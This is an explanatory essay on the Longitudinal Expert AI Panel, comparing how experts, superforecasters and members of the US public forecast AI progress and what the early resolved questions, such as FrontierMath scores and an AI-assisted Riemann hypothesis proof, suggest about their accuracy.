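The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, meets the first two requirements better than any earlier survey of lay people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers. Each monthly survey has five or six forecasting questions, most with detailed rules for deciding the answer, and participants can win prizes for accuracy.

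LEAP's public participants are not a random sample of Americans. The institute first invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier studies on CloudResearch Connect, an online survey platform. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree, and weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party.

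Weighting can't correct for differences in other traits, such as an interest in forecasting. Members of the public spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey for $8, which may reflect such an interest. They may also like AI more than most Americans do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, while 16% of adults gave a positive answer when Pew asked about its impact on society. Differences in the questions and answer options probably explain some of that gap.

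Murphy and colleagues don't appear to have reported how often members of the public use AI, so nobody can compare the forecasts of daily users and non-users. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask respondents about their use. Its *Wave 2* (2025) had 1,022 public respondents. If 24% of them use a chatbot daily, as in Pew's survey, comparing them with the rest would probably detect any difference in average accuracy of at least 0.2 standard deviations. A large panel wouldn't make up for a shortage of independent events, though, and people's habits may have changed since they made their forecasts.

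What LEAP can already compare is experts and the public. These are median forecasts, except for the last row, which is an average:

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
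| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

Across 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more progress, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. The two groups' forecasts still overlapped a great deal. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

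The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored for years, and some of them depend heavily on what participants were told. For work hours, participants were given a starting point of 2%, but a newer version of the underlying study implies about 4%. The public's forecast of 10% is therefore five times the figure they saw but only about 2.5 times the revised one. Whichever group proves more accurate may partly have been lucky in how it responded to a bad baseline.

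Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain why experts' forecasts differ from the public's. Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between these groups showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, but they expected driverless cars to provide just 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, which is lower than the public's forecast.

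Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the accuracy of experts' and the public's forecasts as questions resolve, but the institute doesn't seem to have published that comparison yet.

### The dispute over the "rapid progress" question

On one question, the public seemed to expect faster progress than the experts. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26%, compared with 23% for the experts, and the difference was too large to be sampling error.

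The experts predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute originally presented their answer of 23% for the "rapid" scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One forecaster might see a 25% chance of AI so advanced that every panelist votes "rapid", and expect no "rapid" votes otherwise. Another might be certain that 25% of the panel will vote "rapid" whatever happens, because some people are easily impressed. Both could answer 25%, although the second doesn't expect "rapid" to win.

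The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and revised both its report and its announcement, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. One of the researchers defended the format itself because a future vote gives them something to score. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario describes quite capable AI, so people who expect very little progress have no good option.

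The public's higher answer may not mean much. There were three scenarios, so people who had no idea which was most likely could give each one 33%. If three in ten members of the public did that and the rest agreed with the experts, the public's average would be 26%. On most questions about specific, measurable outcomes, the public expected less progress than the experts.

### Past accuracy and forecasts of AI

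Unusually, many members of LEAP's public sample had made forecasts in the institute's earlier studies, so Murphy and colleagues could check whether people with better forecasting records expected more or less from AI. They were mainly concerned that careless or confused answers might explain why the public differed from the experts.

For each question, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between people's past accuracy scores and their AI forecasts. It uses only the order of the answers, so one extreme answer has little effect on it. Lower accuracy scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less accurate people tended to give higher forecasts.

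All the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.27. Less accurate people tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery and driverless cars, higher electricity use by AI, and a better chance of AI solving a famous maths problem. More accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship. Even with a correlation of 0.27, the less accurate of two people would give the higher forecast only about 59% of the time, so past accuracy is a poor predictor of what a person expects from AI.

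Careless guessing might explain some of the positive correlations. Someone who types a number near 50 for every question will give a very high forecast when the true figure is close to zero, as it was for driverless cars, which provided about 0.3% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. But the same habit should also have raised careless people's forecasts for daily AI companionship, which started at 6%, and on that question the more accurate people gave higher forecasts.

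The accuracy scores in these results come from other studies and measure general forecasting skill. They aren't evidence about familiarity, because they don't measure how much people knew about AI or how accurately they have forecast it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Fourteen months earlier, LEAP participants had estimated the probability that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

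| Deadline | Experts' median | Middle half of experts | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The proof came more than a year before a deadline by which the median expert had given it only a 10% chance of happening. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar forecasts for all three dates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Since all the groups thought a proof this soon was unlikely, it hardly shows which group forecast more accurately.

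A proof in 2026 settles the question as "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution, or that people found it and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is "no".

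Several forecasters noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. A proof published in November 2026 could not win until November 2028, after the first deadline. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication, and a similar delay would miss the 2030 deadline too. But the question's terms require only a report of a solution, not an award, so it could still resolve "yes" much sooner.

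Two people can get the same score even if one understood AI's progress much better than the other. Someone who thought AI would never be creative enough might have given 10% for 2027, but so might someone with a better understanding who expected AI to produce a proof and thought the prize committee would be slow.

Some forecasters also gave high probabilities for reasons that had little to do with this proof. Many cited a hint from the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. In contrast, a mathematician wrote that the current generation of AI didn't seem able to do such creative work. That may have been a fair description of AI in 2025, but the question was about later models, and even someone who knows a field well can assume that future AI will be like current AI.

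If the question resolves "yes", members of the public with worse records will also score better on it, since they gave higher probabilities. It would be odd to conclude that they are the better forecasters, because a longer record covering many subjects is better evidence of skill than one dramatic event.

### FrontierMath and software tasks

FrontierMath offers a slightly better test, because the experts and the public gave different forecasts and one deadline has passed. Both groups knew when they answered in summer 2025 that the best score so far was 19%.

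| Median forecast of the best score | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% |

By August 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 had scored 29%, above the public's forecast for the end of the year. A prediction market titled *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* later resolved "yes". If LEAP counts the same result as the market did, the experts' median was closer than the public's, because any score above 29% is nearer to the experts' forecast. The two forecasts were only four points apart, and the larger disagreement about 2027 has yet to be settled.

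In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's measure of the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's median was already too low. The experts' median will be closer than the public's if the record at the end of the year is above 3.2 hours.

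The groups disagreed much more about when AI would complete eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Taken together, the public's two medians imply that the length of tasks AI can complete would double in about eight months and then take roughly another decade to grow less than threefold. A typical respondent may not have noticed this, because the answer to one question was a number of hours and the answer to the other was a year. Lay forecasts can depend on how a question is asked, even when the people answering are engaged and paid for their time.

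These early results favour the experts over the public, but they come from a period of fast progress and concern mathematics and software, where AI has improved especially quickly. They also don't show whether members of the public who use AI every day forecast more accurately than those who don't.

### Who changed their minds by 2026

LEAP repeated one of its first questions in spring 2026, so the two sets of answers show how much each group's expectations changed in about nine months. The question was how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. The figures are average expected levels among people who answered both times.

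| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public hardly changed its rating, while superforecasters raised theirs by more than five times as much. The gap between the two groups doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 levels. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so a small shift can mean a large change in expected impact.

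Superforecasters may have paid closer attention to AI's progress in those months, or they may have been more willing to admit that their first answer was too low. The public may have seen the same progress but doubted that it would change society much. A person can accept that AI will soon do eight-hour software tasks and still expect laws, habits and slow-moving companies to limit its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't break down the public's answers by AI use, so it isn't clear whether frequent users changed their minds more than others.

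People can also change their minds without becoming more accurate. Murphy and colleagues decided from the start not to resolve this question because its answer is inherently subjective, so LEAP won't be able to score anyone's rating, even in 2040.
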